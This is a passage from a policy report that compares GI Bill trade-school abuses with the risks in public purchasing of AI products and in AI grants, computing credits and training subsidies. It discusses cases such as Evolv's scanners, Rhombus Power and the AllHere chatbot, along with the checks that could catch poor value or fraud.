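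Congress also excused schools from reporting the ratio for each course if veterans made up no more than 35 percent of all their students. Colleges with few veterans had complained about the paperwork, and the VA expected the exemption to cover at least 95 percent of schools. Veterans Education Success estimated from 2017 data that only 178 of 6,117 schools should have been reporting their ratios. Exempt schools still had to obey the rule itself, but some thought they didn't. A large college with few veterans overall could also hire an outside firm to run one expensive course filled almost entirely with veterans.

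In 1992 Congress copied the idea for Title IV student aid, requiring for-profit schools to get at least 15 percent of their revenue from other sources. In 1998 it cut this to 10 percent, creating what is now called the 90-10 rule. But veterans' benefits did not count as Title IV money, so for every $10 a school received from the GI Bill, it could take another $90 in Title IV grants and loans.

Students on federal grants counted as private customers under the 85-15 rule, and GI Bill money counted as private revenue under the 90-10 rule. A for-profit college with half its students on the GI Bill and the other half on federal grants could therefore pass both tests without receiving any private money.

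The 2008 GI Bill went back to paying schools directly, although the older Montgomery GI Bill, which paid veterans a monthly allowance, stayed in force. In 1972 Senator Strom Thurmond had opposed a proposal to pay schools directly because "there were so many abuses" when the government had done it before. Direct payment let Congress cover colleges' widely varying prices, which the flat 1952 payment had not done. It also made veterans far more valuable to for-profit colleges, which recruited them more aggressively, partly to stay within the 90-10 rule.

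In 2021 Congress required for-profit colleges to count veterans' benefits and other federal education money towards the 90 percent limit. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have loosened the rule again. *Advocates push Senate to drop changes in 90/10 rule for vets benefits* (Shane, 2025) reported on the campaign against the change. The final law did not include the change.

### Students at schools that lost federal aid

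Supporters of for-profit schools have long argued that strict rules hurt the students they are meant to protect, who may have nowhere else to go. The best test of this argument comes from a different safeguard, a limit on loan defaults. By 1990 the default rate on federal loans among for-profit students had reached 41 percent. Congress responded by removing any school with a default rate above 35 percent from the federal aid programmes, and set the limit to fall to 30 percent in 1993. The Century Foundation reports that 607 schools eventually lost access. Schools had much less control over their default rates than over their own job surveys, because the rates came from loan records.

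Stephanie Cellini, Rajeev Darolia and Lesley Turner studied these sanctions in *Where Do Students Go When For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?* (2020). They compared how the number of students with Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, changed at sanctioned colleges and at their local competitors. Enrolment fell sharply at the sanctioned for-profit colleges. Nearby community colleges gained 60 to 70 percent as many students as those colleges lost, and community college students were less likely to default. Nearby for-profit colleges that had not broken the limit also lost students, perhaps because the sanctions made people warier of the whole sector.

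So most of the students had somewhere else to go, and they were probably better off financially there. The study does not show that they learned more, and a minority seem not to have enrolled anywhere locally. The result also depended on cheap public colleges with room for more students. In 1946, veterans looking for a trade course often had no such alternative, and Black veterans in the South had even fewer options.

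## AI products that public bodies buy under contract

When a public body buys an AI product under contract, its own staff usually use it. A bad product should be easier to notice than a bad trade school was, because the VA paid for classes its officials did not attend. But officials who cannot judge the technology may choose badly, and the people who notice a fault may have no say over the contract.

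### From need to renewal

An agency buying an AI product first writes down what the product has to do, such as answer parents' questions outside office hours or search satellite images faster. If the agency asks for "AI" without describing a task, nobody can later show that the seller failed to deliver.

Officials then pick a seller. They can invite bids and score them, or make a direct award, which means negotiating with one company without a competition. US federal rules allow a direct award when, for example, only one company can do the work or the need is urgent. Scoring bids involves a lot of reading, so a company with good writers can do well even if its product is unfinished. With a direct award, there are no losing bidders who have a reason to point out problems with the chosen product.

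The seller usually demonstrates the product before the agency signs the contract or soon after. A persuasive demonstration can prove little. Suppose an agency lends a company 1,000 old files to prepare software that spots fraudulent benefit claims. If the company demonstrates the software on the same files, the software can score perfectly by memorising the answers. The agency can learn whether it works on new claims only by testing it on files the company has never seen.

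An agency owes payment once an official accepts a product, confirming that it is what the agency ordered. In ordinary federal purchases of goods, acceptance is usually final unless the agency later discovers a hidden defect, fraud or a gross mistake amounting to fraud. Testing the product before acceptance is therefore an important protection for the buyer. But many AI products are subscriptions, which may have no delivery day when someone must run a test.

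By the time the contract comes up for renewal, staff may have built their work around the product, and the official who chose it would have to admit a mistake to drop it. A useless product can also be renewed, because people rarely complain about software they no longer use.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Even careful officials cannot write everything they want into a contract in terms a court could enforce. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, analyses this problem, with private prisons as its main example. A government can specify the number of guards, but it is much harder to specify how a guard should treat a frightened or violent prisoner.

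In their model, a contractor can make two kinds of change that the contract does not cover. It can cut costs, which may lower quality. It needs no permission to do this and keeps all the savings. It can also improve quality, but it earns more for this only if the government agrees to pay more, and the two sides are assumed to split the gain equally. The invented figures below apply this to a company that runs a chatbot for a school district.

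| Change the contract does not cover | Company's saving | Value to the district | Cost of making the change | Company's gain | Gain to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop checking the answers in Spanish | $80,000 | −$150,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | −$80,000 |
| Add a feature that parents need | $0 | $100,000 | $60,000 | −$10,000 | $40,000 |

The company makes the harmful cut and skips the useful improvement. In the model, a public employee running the chatbot would have less reason to make either change, because he needs his employer's approval and gets only a small part of the gain. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore favoured contractors where improvements matter a lot and competition or contract terms can limit harmful cost-cutting. They favoured public provision where cuts do serious harm, improvements matter little, or corruption in purchasing is severe.

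Buying AI from companies makes sense for most purposes, because the technology improves quickly and few agencies could build a leading model themselves. But a seller can cut costs in ways that are hard to see, such as switching to a cheaper model or testing new versions less. Trade-school owners had a similar incentive after Congress froze their rates in 1949, since a school that spent less on teaching kept the difference.

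A district can write some quality requirements into the contract. It could require the chatbot to answer 95 out of 100 questions on a secret list correctly, and repeat the test every term with new questions. But it cannot list every question a worried parent might ask. In the model, the buyer can see poor quality but cannot prove it in court. A buyer of AI may not be able to see it, so a product that never worked could go unnoticed as easily as one that has got worse.

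### AI washing and Evolv's weapons scanners

AI washing means claiming that a product uses AI, or that its AI performs better than it does, to sell the product or raise money. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, penalised two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI. As with the trade schools' advertising, an over-optimistic claim may be sincere, so it helps to ask what evidence the seller had when making it.

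Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects. It advertised that AI let the scanner pick out weapons while ignoring phones and keys, so people did not have to empty their pockets. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said Evolv had too little evidence for its claims. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and school systems made up half of Evolv's business. The digital-rights group EFF reported that a typical contract cost five times as much as traditional metal detectors and that one Kentucky district had spent $17 million.

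In November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had deceived customers. Evolv had claimed that its weapons scanner would detect all weapons, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70 percent. The FTC alleged that scanners in schools had missed weapons while stopping students over laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent, according to the complaint.

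The FTC also challenged Evolv's use of the label "AI". According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the FTC alleged that Evolv made "a very deliberate choice" to market the scanner as AI. The FTC said the difference between a "weapons detection" system and a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detected only metal.

The evidence Evolv offered buyers was also disputed. Evolv advertised a report by a sports-security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings. The BBC reported separately that Evolv had falsely claimed that the British government had tested and approved its technology. If these accounts are right, a school that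 asked for independent proof before buying would have received misleading evidence.

No court has tested these allegations. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the settlement, which a judge approved on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no money. It must now have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products work. Evolv said that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", and told NBC Chicago that the inquiry had concerned past marketing. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that at average settings the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives.

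Most schools could not use the settlement to cancel their Evolv contracts. The multi-year contracts themselves gave them no right to cancel (Holyoak, 2024, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). The settlement order let schools cancel if they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they began using them. Evolv estimated that the customers who could cancel provided about 4 percent of its recurring revenue. Holyoak backed the complaint but thought the FTC had no power to rewrite the contracts, while Ferguson thought the order was only just within its authority.

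Many schools wanted to keep their Evolv scanners. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, interviewed security officials who praised the scanners, and several districts said publicly that they were keeping them. The article's publisher is affiliated with an investment fund that held Evolv shares, so it stood to gain from favorable coverage. But the officials were speaking from experience, and one in Madera, California, had asked law enforcement staff to carry weapons through the scanners before he trusted them. The district in Utica, New York, where the stabbing happened, cancelled its contract. Its superintendent told the BBC that the scanner "truly, truly does not find knives".

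Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, help explain how both views could be sincere. Over seven months the county's scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, or nearly one person in four. Staff confirmed 123 of those threats as weapons, or about one alarm in 272. Staff saw every false alarm and every weapon the scanners caught but had no way to count the weapons that got through, so a school could be satisfied for years with a scanner that missed half the knives.

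A pilot in normal use doesn't reveal how many weapons the scanner misses either, even if it lasts longer than 30 days. A school can learn the miss rate only by sending weapons through on purpose, as Madera did, and repeating the test many times. If a tester carries a knife through 30 times and the alarm sounds every time, the scanner could still plausibly miss one knife in ten.

Another point in Evolv's favour is that weapons incidents fell 71 percent during a pilot in Alexandria, Virginia. But students may bring fewer weapons to a school with any kind of scanner, and Alexandria did not compare Evolv's with a cheaper metal detector. A district deciding whether to pay five times as much needs that comparison. In 2024, Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was still investigating it, according to Government Technology magazine.

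Evolv does not fit the definition of a fly-by-night provider. It is a listed company, and sports stadiums and Disney theme parks also pay for its scanners with their own money. Like the Burnham beauty school in Chicago, it had a reputation to lose and still allegedly misled public bodies about something they found hard to check. A stadium's satisfaction with the scanners is also a poor guide for a school, because a stadium may care more about moving crowds quickly than about finding small knives.

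### Rhombus Power's forecasts for the military

Rhombus Power, a California company, sells AI forecasts of military events to the US government and its allies. The fullest account of its record is *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an investigation published in October 2026 by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Rhombus's chief executive, Anshu Roy, said that its platform had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he said the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. The company also claimed to have predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India.

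Such claims are difficult to check even when they are true. Visitors to Rhombus's booth at an exhibition could put on virtual-reality headsets and watch slideshows of case studies about its forecasts, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*. A seller can leave failed forecasts out of its case studies. A high success rate would not be enough to show that the product is useful either, because a forecaster who says every morning that North Korea will not launch a missile that day will usually be right. The Ukraine forecast also has to be compared with what others expected, because US officials were publicly warning of an invasion from late 2021. To judge the product, a buyer would need dated predictions, including the false alarms, and a record of what its own analysts expected at the time.

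POGO reported that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised, citing former employees, government officials, emails and military assessments. Military officials warned the company's staff, including Roy, several times to stop going around official contracting channels. Staff from at least one military command believed that Rhombus was trying to use its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures.

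About a dozen prominent national security figures were associated with Rhombus, including Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official. Flournoy advised Rhombus and was managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that helped Rhombus pitch to military leaders. When funding from US Special Operations Command was in doubt, Roy wrote to Flournoy, "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM", and suggested a talk with the commander. Such introductions are not illegal in themselves, but they create a risk that a commander will hear about a product from a respected former colleague before hearing from the staff who use it.

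The military assessments are the strongest part of POGO's evidence, because the military staff who wrote them had the least reason to exaggerate. Former employees may hold grudges. A former vice president sued Rhombus in the summer of 2026, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of products it sold overseas. A Rhombus spokesperson replied that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate his allegations, so the lawsuit does not yet add much to the case against the company.

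The government kept buying. The New Republic described a five-year Pentagon contract with a $200 million ceiling as close to expiring. POGO links to a 26 September 2025 announcement of a contract with the same ceiling, which looks like a renewal. The ceiling limits what the Pentagon may order, so actual payments may be much smaller.

Rhombus also won a multi-year foreign military sale that US taxpayers are financing. The payment arrangement is close to the GI Bill's, since a foreign military uses the product and the US government pays for it. The foreign military loses little if the forecasts are poor, and the US officials who pay for them do not depend on them. Rhombus works only for the US government and its allies, so it has no private customers whose purchases might reassure a public buyer, perhaps only because there is little private demand for forecasts of missile launches.

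Checks on military purchases may be getting weaker. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons systems, making it harder to be sure that systems using AI will work as promised. At the same time, *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes Silicon Valley firms as having opened the Pentagon's chequebook "wide".

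### AllHere and the Los Angeles schools

AllHere Education resembles the vanished trade schools more closely, because it collapsed soon after receiving public money. The start-up had a contract worth up to $6 million to build an AI chatbot called "Ed" for students in the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the country. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho promoted Ed heavily in 2024. The district paid AllHere $3 million but ended its dealings with the company about three months after unveiling Ed, and AllHere went bankrupt (Ding and Watson, 2026, *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm*).

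In November 2024 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft against AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin. In the Justice Department's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024), prosecutors alleged that she had defrauded investors of millions of dollars by inflating the company's finances. They did not charge her with cheating the school district, and the charges do not settle whether Ed worked. In June 2026 the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search and months on paid* (2026) still described her only as having been indicted.

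On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters. It also searched a property near Miami that, according to the Miami Herald, belonged to Debra Kerr, an education-technology salesperson who had worked with AllHere. The Associated Press reported that the investigation appeared to relate to the AllHere contract, but by June the authorities had given no details. As of March, they had not accused Carvalho of wrongdoing, and he had earlier denied any personal involvement in choosing the company.

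The news site The 74 reported that Kerr had ties to Carvalho dating from his years running Miami's schools, and that her son, who worked for AllHere, had pitched its technology to Los Angeles school leaders. These ties don't show that anyone broke the law.

The school board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the searches. He resigned in a letter dated 21 June, saying he wanted students to learn "without distraction". Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD letters* that the board had moved to dismiss Carvalho before he resigned. After Smith-Griffin's indictment, Carvalho had promised a task force to examine what went wrong with the chatbot, but by March 2026 the district had announced nothing about it.

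Kerr said AllHere never paid her a $630,000 commission for closing the sale. The commission would have been about a tenth of the contract's maximum value and a fifth of what the district paid. The VA saw the trade schools' costs and refused to count sales commissions among them, but a school district that agrees to a fixed price may never learn how much of it goes to the person who made the introduction.

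AllHere may not have been a fly-by-night provider. A company that misleads its investors can still be trying to build a good product for its customers, and an honest start-up can run out of money. Either way, the district had paid half of the contract's maximum value within months of the launch and had little hope of recovering money from a bankrupt company. Studying AllHere's accounts more closely might not have helped. If the prosecutors are right, investors with millions at stake misjudged the company's finances, and a school purchasing office would probably have done no better. Holding back most of the payment until the chatbot had passed a test would have protected the district even if the accounts were false.

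### How common such purchases are

These three cases became public through a bankruptcy, emails that reached a watchdog's reporters, and a stabbing. Most disappointing software produces none of these. Nobody knows what share of bad purchases becomes public, so three known cases could mean about thirty in total if the share is one in ten, or three thousand if it is one in a thousand.

What to count is also unclear. Evolv is one seller, but its advertising may have influenced purchases at hundreds of schools. Only Rhombus, of the three, sold to the federal government, so the 1,743 federal contracts in the Brookings study are the wrong total to compare with the other two. Some of Rhombus's work is classified, so most outsiders cannot examine it.

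An auditor could estimate the failure rate by choosing contracts at random, as the VA's inspector general did with state approving agencies in 2018. The auditor would then check whether the buying agency had tested each product before accepting it, whether the product met the contract's terms, and whether staff still used it. GAO's 2026 review covered only 13 AI purchases, which is too few. Even if GAO had picked them at random and found three failures, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 5 to 54 percent. With 20 failures in 100 contracts, the range would narrow to about 13 to 29 percent.

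There is less evidence of outright fraud against public buyers here than there was for the trade schools. Teague's committee listed about fifty court cases that had ended in convictions, while none of the three AI cases rests on a court's finding that the seller defrauded a public body. AI sellers may be more honest, or prosecutors may be at an early stage, since the GI Bill cases that ended in 2024 concerned payments made years before. It may also be harder to prove that a company lied about the quality of a product it delivered, such as a chatbot, than to prove that a trade school billed the VA for students who did not exist.

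## Grants, computing credits and training subsidies for AI

Unlike the staff of an agency that buys an AI product, officials who hand out grants, computing credits or training subsidies do not use what the public has paid for, so they depend on their checks before payment and on whether anyone checks afterwards.

### Research grants to small businesses

Small AI companies can apply for federal research money through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982. Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2 percent of it for these awards. Eleven agencies take part, and they committed $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). That total covers every field of research, so it is a poor measure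 of spending on AI. The programme's legal authority lapsed for six months until President Trump signed a law on 13 April 2026 extending it to the end of September 2031.

A company first applies for a small Phase I award to test an idea, then for a larger Phase II award to develop it. Agency reviewers choose among the proposals. Before paying, agencies check that the company is eligible and that nobody else is funding the same work. *Small Business Innovation Research* (2021), a review by the audit office GAO, found that most agencies had fully met at least eight of the ten minimum requirements for preventing fraud. But in 2024 GAO found that most agencies' assessments of their fraud risks fell short of good practice, and that some agencies did not know they had to report convictions for inclusion in the programme's public list.

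That list, *Report Fraud, Waste & Abuse*, includes a former Purdue University professor, sentenced in 2020 for a scheme to defraud the National Science Foundation, and a Kansas engineering firm that paid $672,352 to settle false claims allegations. In other cases the government has alleged lies about where the work was done or who did it. Advanced Global Services won an Air Force award in 2019 to develop a coating for gun barrels, and certified that it would do the work in the United States. According to AFOSI, the Air Force's investigative office, the work went to another company, and the case settled for $223,618. In the Department of Justice's *New York Educational Technology Company Agrees to Settle Federal Grant Fraud Claims*, prosecutors alleged that LangInnov did its research abroad and charged the same payroll to its research award and a pandemic relief loan.

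An investigator could prove these allegations from payroll records and addresses without understanding the technology. It is much harder to catch a company that hires the right people in the right place but makes no serious attempt at the research. Research often fails, so a final report on a failed AI model may look the same whether or not the company seriously tried to build it.

GAO examined 37 fraud schemes in SBIR and a related programme for joint work with research institutions, and found that they often affected several agencies. It also found thousands of companies with at least one sign of risk in award data for 2016 to 2021 (GAO's *Small Business Research and Development Programs*). These signs warrant a closer look but don't prove fraud, so the true number of frauds could be close to 37 or many times higher.

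Some companies, which critics call "SBIR mills", allegedly live on these awards without ever selling much. Suppose a proposal costs $4,000 to write, one in ten wins, and each award leaves the owner $60,000 in salary and profit. Each proposal then earns $6,000 on average, a net gain of $2,000 regardless of how the research turns out. Fifty proposals a year would net the owner $100,000.

The Small Business Administration, which coordinates the programme, has two tests for repeat winners. One measures how often a company moves from Phase I to Phase II, and the other counts the sales, investment and patents that follow its Phase II awards. A company that fails either test is barred from Phase I awards for at least a year. The first test does little to stop a mill, because a company that writes good proposals can pass it by winning more federal money. The second is more useful because it measures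 support from outside customers and investors, but officials had completed it only once, in 2014, because they had trouble collecting and verifying the data (FedScoop's *SBA innovation program hobbled by database errors, GAO says*).

From fiscal year 2027, each agency must instead limit how many proposals a company can submit. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes the limits as an attempt to fix the problem of mills. A limit of ten would cut the hypothetical owner's $100,000 to $20,000. But it would also stop a productive laboratory from submitting an eleventh good proposal, and an owner might avoid the limit by registering a second company.

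Most mills are probably not fly-by-night providers, because they have a reputation to protect. They need to win awards again next year from officials who have read their earlier reports. Some may also do research that agencies want and private customers don't, such as work on military sensors. The public still gets poor value if the owner's main skill is writing proposals, but a rule against new companies would not help.

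The 2026 law also created "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a Phase II award. A company must match the award dollar for dollar, but the match need not show that private investors believe in the product, because all of it can come from federal sources outside the two small-business programmes. Congress made a similar mistake with the GI Bill when it let students on federal grants count as outside customers.

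### Computing credits

In January 2024 the National Science Foundation and ten other federal agencies opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives US researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models. Applicants describe their projects, and reviewers decide who gets time on publicly funded supercomputers or on companies' cloud services. Companies donated some of the computing, so a wasted credit does not always cost taxpayers its full price.

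India's IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, pays up to 40 percent of the price when start-ups, researchers and students rent AI processors from private suppliers. The European Union's AI Factories, which are centres built around publicly funded supercomputers, offer start-ups and small companies free computing time.

The simplest abuse is reselling subsidized computing time. If an hour on a processor normally costs $1.00 and the government pays 40 cents of it, an approved start-up pays 60 cents. It can then sell the hour to an unapproved company for 80 cents. Each gains 20 cents, and the start-up does none of the research in its application. With free credits, the seller keeps the whole 80 cents. The buyer doesn't need access to the account, because the start-up can run the buyer's job and send back the results. This is harder than selling a television set from a repair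 course, since the seller has to find a buyer and the supplier keeps a record of who used the machine.

An applicant can also propose a worthy project and then use the computing for something else. In a 2014 report to Congress, the National Science Foundation's inspector general described a researcher who used more than $150,000 of agency-funded computing at two universities to generate bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The public lost at least fifteen times what the researcher gained, but he still profited because the computing was free to him.

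Some credits are wasted without any dishonesty. A team may request twice what it needs in case an experiment goes wrong, then leave the surplus unused while other applicants wait. Free credits encourage this. India's scheme should waste less this way, because a start-up that pays 60 percent of the price has a good reason not to rent processors it won't use.

A subsidy paid to the supplier allows a different fraud. A supplier and a friendly start-up could report 10,000 hours that nobody used. At the prices above, the government would pay the supplier $4,000, and the supplier could quietly return the start-up's $6,000 and split the $4,000 with it. Trade schools used the same method when they billed for students who had never enrolled. In this case the start-up would have to be a partner in the fraud, so it would not complain.

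Public bodies are better placed to catch these abuses than the VA was with the trade schools, because computers record which account ran a job, for how long and on how many processors. These records would reveal idle allocations immediately and invented hours fairly quickly, if someone other than the supplier could see them. But a processor is just as busy training a customer's model as training the model in the application. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would have to compare the project's results with the computing it used, and a small project may not justify the expense.

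### Technology courses for veterans

Training subsidies share many of the GI Bill's features, and in one programme the same agency paid to train veterans. Veteran Employment Through Technology Education Courses (VET TEC) began as a five-year pilot in April 2019 and paid for short courses in computer programming, software, data processing, information sciences and media applications. AI is not on the list, but a course in building AI systems would fit under programming or software.

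The pilot tied a school's income to results, which the GI Bill had never done. The VA paid 25 percent of the tuition when the veteran attended the first day of class, 25 percent on completion, and the last 50 percent only if the veteran found "meaningful employment" within 180 days, meaning a job, promotion or self-employment that used the training. Schools could also become "preferred providers" by promising to refund the tuition of any graduate who did not find such work. In return, the VA lifted its cap on their tuition and its limit on the share of subsidised students.

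GAO's *Veterans Employment* (2025) reports that the VA spent nearly $262 million and recorded 20,326 enrolments. Veterans completed the course in 16,416 cases, or 81 percent, and reported meaningful employment in 7,302, or 44 percent of completions and 36 percent of enrolments. At those rates, the payment formula would give a school about 63 cents per dollar of tuition.

The 44 percent figure may be too low, because some veterans found jobs without reporting them. But schools had a strong reason to collect the paperwork, since half the tuition depended on it. The figure also has no comparison group. Veterans who wanted to work in technology might have found jobs anyway, and layoffs in the industry may have lowered job placement for good courses as well as bad ones.

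At preferred providers, 52 percent of completions led to jobs, against 41 percent elsewhere. But GAO puts their completion rate at 65 percent, against 76 percent for the others. On these figures, about 34 of every 100 veterans who enrolled with a preferred provider found a job, compared with 31 elsewhere. The completion rates are uncertain, however, because two groups with rates of 65 and 76 percent cannot have a combined rate of 81 percent.

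The table uses invented figures to show how the payment formula changes a school's incentives. Tuition is $10,000, and 90 percent of students complete the course. A good school spends $6,000 on each student and gets 80 percent of its graduates into jobs. A bad school spends $1,000, mostly to show old videos, and gets 10 percent into jobs.

| What the school does | Profit per student if the VA pays in full at the start | Profit under the VET TEC formula | Profit under the formula with a refund promise |
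|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches well | $4,000 | $2,350 | $1,450 |
| Plays old videos | $9,000 | $4,200 | $150 |
| Plays old videos and forges a job for every graduate | $9,000 | $8,250 | $8,250 |

Holding back half the tuition makes the bad school less profitable, but it still earns more than the good one because the first two payments easily cover the cost of the videos. The VA would have to hold back about 80 percent to make the good school more profitable. A refund promise also makes the good school more profitable, as long as the VA collects the refunds. GAO identified about $28.4 million in payments to preferred providers that the VA might be entitled to recover, roughly a seventh of all the tuition it paid in the pilot. The VA had no written procedure for finding these payments.

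Paying training providers by results gives them a strong incentive to fake those results. Jeffrey Williams was a career services manager at a school that taught cybersecurity to veterans. Between July 2022 and May 2024 he forged job offers and veterans' signatures to claim about $2.9 million for at least 189 veterans, according to the Department of Justice's *School Official Pleads Guilty to 2.9M Scheme to Defraud Veterans’ Education Programs* (2025). The announcement does not name VET TEC, but the case matches the only suspected fraud from the pilot that, according to GAO, the VA referred to its inspector general. The VA also removed two providers whose graduates had supposedly become self-employed, after staff could not find the graduates' businesses in state listings, which the providers did not control.

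The VA screened providers strictly before admitting them to the programme. It rejected 165 of 221 applications, most commonly because the applicant had not shown that it was financially sound. It monitored providers much less closely after admission, making only two formal site visits. It never published a planned scorecard of providers' quality because it did not have enough staff to finish it.

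Only 115 veterans, fewer than one in a hundred, complained through the VA's feedback tool, which did not list VET TEC as an option. One reported moving to another state for in-person classes but never having one. A veteran who took a 2023 course said it relied on videos from 2014. Others alleged that schools had withheld their certificates until they signed the employment form, or had tried to charge them tuition when they found no job. GAO did not test these allegations, but the last two describe pressure one would expect when a school's income depends on a student's signature.

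VA OIG's *Veteran Readiness and Employment Staff Improperly Sent Participants* (2024) confirmed that staff of a separate programme for disabled veterans had authorised 42 people to take VET TEC courses without the required waiver. Thirty-three enrolled, at a cost of $387,000. The staff had received no training on VET TEC and did not know the rule. The amount was small, but one provider accounted for 31 of the 42 authorisations, and its official had emailed forms instead of using the VA's enrolment system. Federal Times reported that the inspector general's office also objected to a law that let some veterans collect a VET TEC housing allowance on top of another VA benefit.

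Congress authorised a new version of VET TEC in January 2025, with funding until September 2027 and at most 4,000 students a year. By November 2026 veterans could apply for it, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VET TEC 2.0 (high-tech program)*. Students must have served at least 36 months on active duty and be under 62. A school must have taught the course for at least a year, charge veterans the same as other students, and use instructors whom the VA accepts as experts. If a course includes any distance learning, the school must have had GI Bill approval for five years.

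The Department of Veterans Affairs' slides, *Veteran Employment through Technology Education Courses (VET TEC 2.0) program* (2026), set a tougher condition for the last half of the payment. The graduate must keep the job for 180 days, or for a year if the school itself is the employer. This should stop a school from briefly hiring its own graduates to qualify. A school can also earn the last half if the graduate enrols in further education in the same field, and the slides set no minimum length for that course. A school whose graduates can't find work therefore has a reason to steer them into another course, perhaps one that the ordinary GI Bill pays for.

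Preferred providers no longer have to promise refunds, provided that 70 percent of their graduates find full-time work in the field. Either the refund promise or the job record exempts them from the 85-15 rule for VET TEC students. A school with no savings can promise refunds as easily as a large, stable school that could pay them. The VA's check on finances therefore matters most for the schools it exempts from needing outside customers.

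The programme is also hard to judge in time because its results take so long to appear. A veteran who started a 28-week course in July 2026 would finish in January 2027, and could take until July 2027 to find a job and until January 2028 to have held it for 180 days. By then the programme's funding will have run out unless Congress renews it.

### Pell Grants for short courses

Pell Grants have generally not covered courses shorter than 15 weeks. A July 2025 law extended them, as Workforce Pell, to courses of 8 to 15 weeks and 150 to 599 hours. Schools could apply for approval from 1 July 2026, according to Federal Student Aid's *Effective Dates for Workforce Pell and Federal Pell Grant Ineligibility Provisions* (2026). Education Week (2026) reported that a student on a course of just under 15 weeks could receive about $4,310. An eight-week course in using AI tools at work could qualify if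 it met the other conditions.

The Department of Education's final rule, *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), requires two approvals for a course. A state's governor must find that the course meets employers' needs and leads to a recognised qualification. The federal education secretary then checks that the course has run for at least 12 months, that at least 70 percent of students complete it within one and a half times its normal length, and that at least 70 percent are in work about six months later. A course that fails in two years out of three loses its eligibility, according to *Final Workforce Pell Grant Regulations Issued*, a summary by the college-access association NCAN.

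Some of the rule's provisions would have stopped past abuses of the GI Bill. The rule bans correspondence courses. It also limits an outside company to teaching 25 percent of a course, or somewhat more in an apprenticeship, so a college cannot simply lend its name to a private firm, as some did in the 1970s. When a course fails, the school must wait two years before restarting it or offering a substantially similar one.

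Workforce Pell's job placement test is weak at first. Until 2028 a graduate in any job counts as placed, according to the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors' *ED Publishes Final Workforce Pell Regulations*, though the New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Simplified Rule* has the temporary standards lasting through the 2028–29 school year. A student who returns to a warehouse job after an AI course therefore counts as a success. In the VET TEC pilot only 44 percent of completions led to related work, so many technology courses that pass now might fail once the job has to match the training. The later test still accepts a job in a "comparable" occupation with high pay, high skill or strong demand.

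From 2030 the rule also bars a school from charging more than its graduates' median earnings minus 150 percent of the federal poverty guideline for one person, after an adjustment for local prices. At the 2025 guideline of $15,650, 150 percent is about $23,500, so a course whose graduates earn $30,000 could charge up to about $6,500, and one whose graduates earn $23,000 would lose its eligibility. The earnings figures are a large improvement on the job surveys of the 1970s because they come from a federal agency, so a school cannot inflate them by choosing which graduates to survey.

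The rule calculates "value-added earnings" by comparing students' earnings after the course with the poverty line, not with their earnings before it. The calculation leaves out dropouts and graduates who are not working. People with bachelor's degrees can use the grants, so a school could recruit recent university graduates whose pay was about to rise anyway. A worthless course could then pass the test and have a high limit on its tuition. Pell Grants go only to students with low incomes, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

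Students may also have to pay part of the price. If a course costs $6,000 and the grant is $4,310, the student must pay the remaining $1,690 and has a reason to ask whether the course is worth it. If the course costs $4,300, the student might pay nothing. Weak schools will therefore probably set their tuition close to the grant, as trade schools set theirs just under $500 in 1947.

### How closely each channel matches the GI Bill

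Training subsidies most resemble the GI Bill, followed by computing credits and then research grants. The resemblance depends on whether users pay for the service themselves and whether whoever approves the seller monitors what happens afterward.

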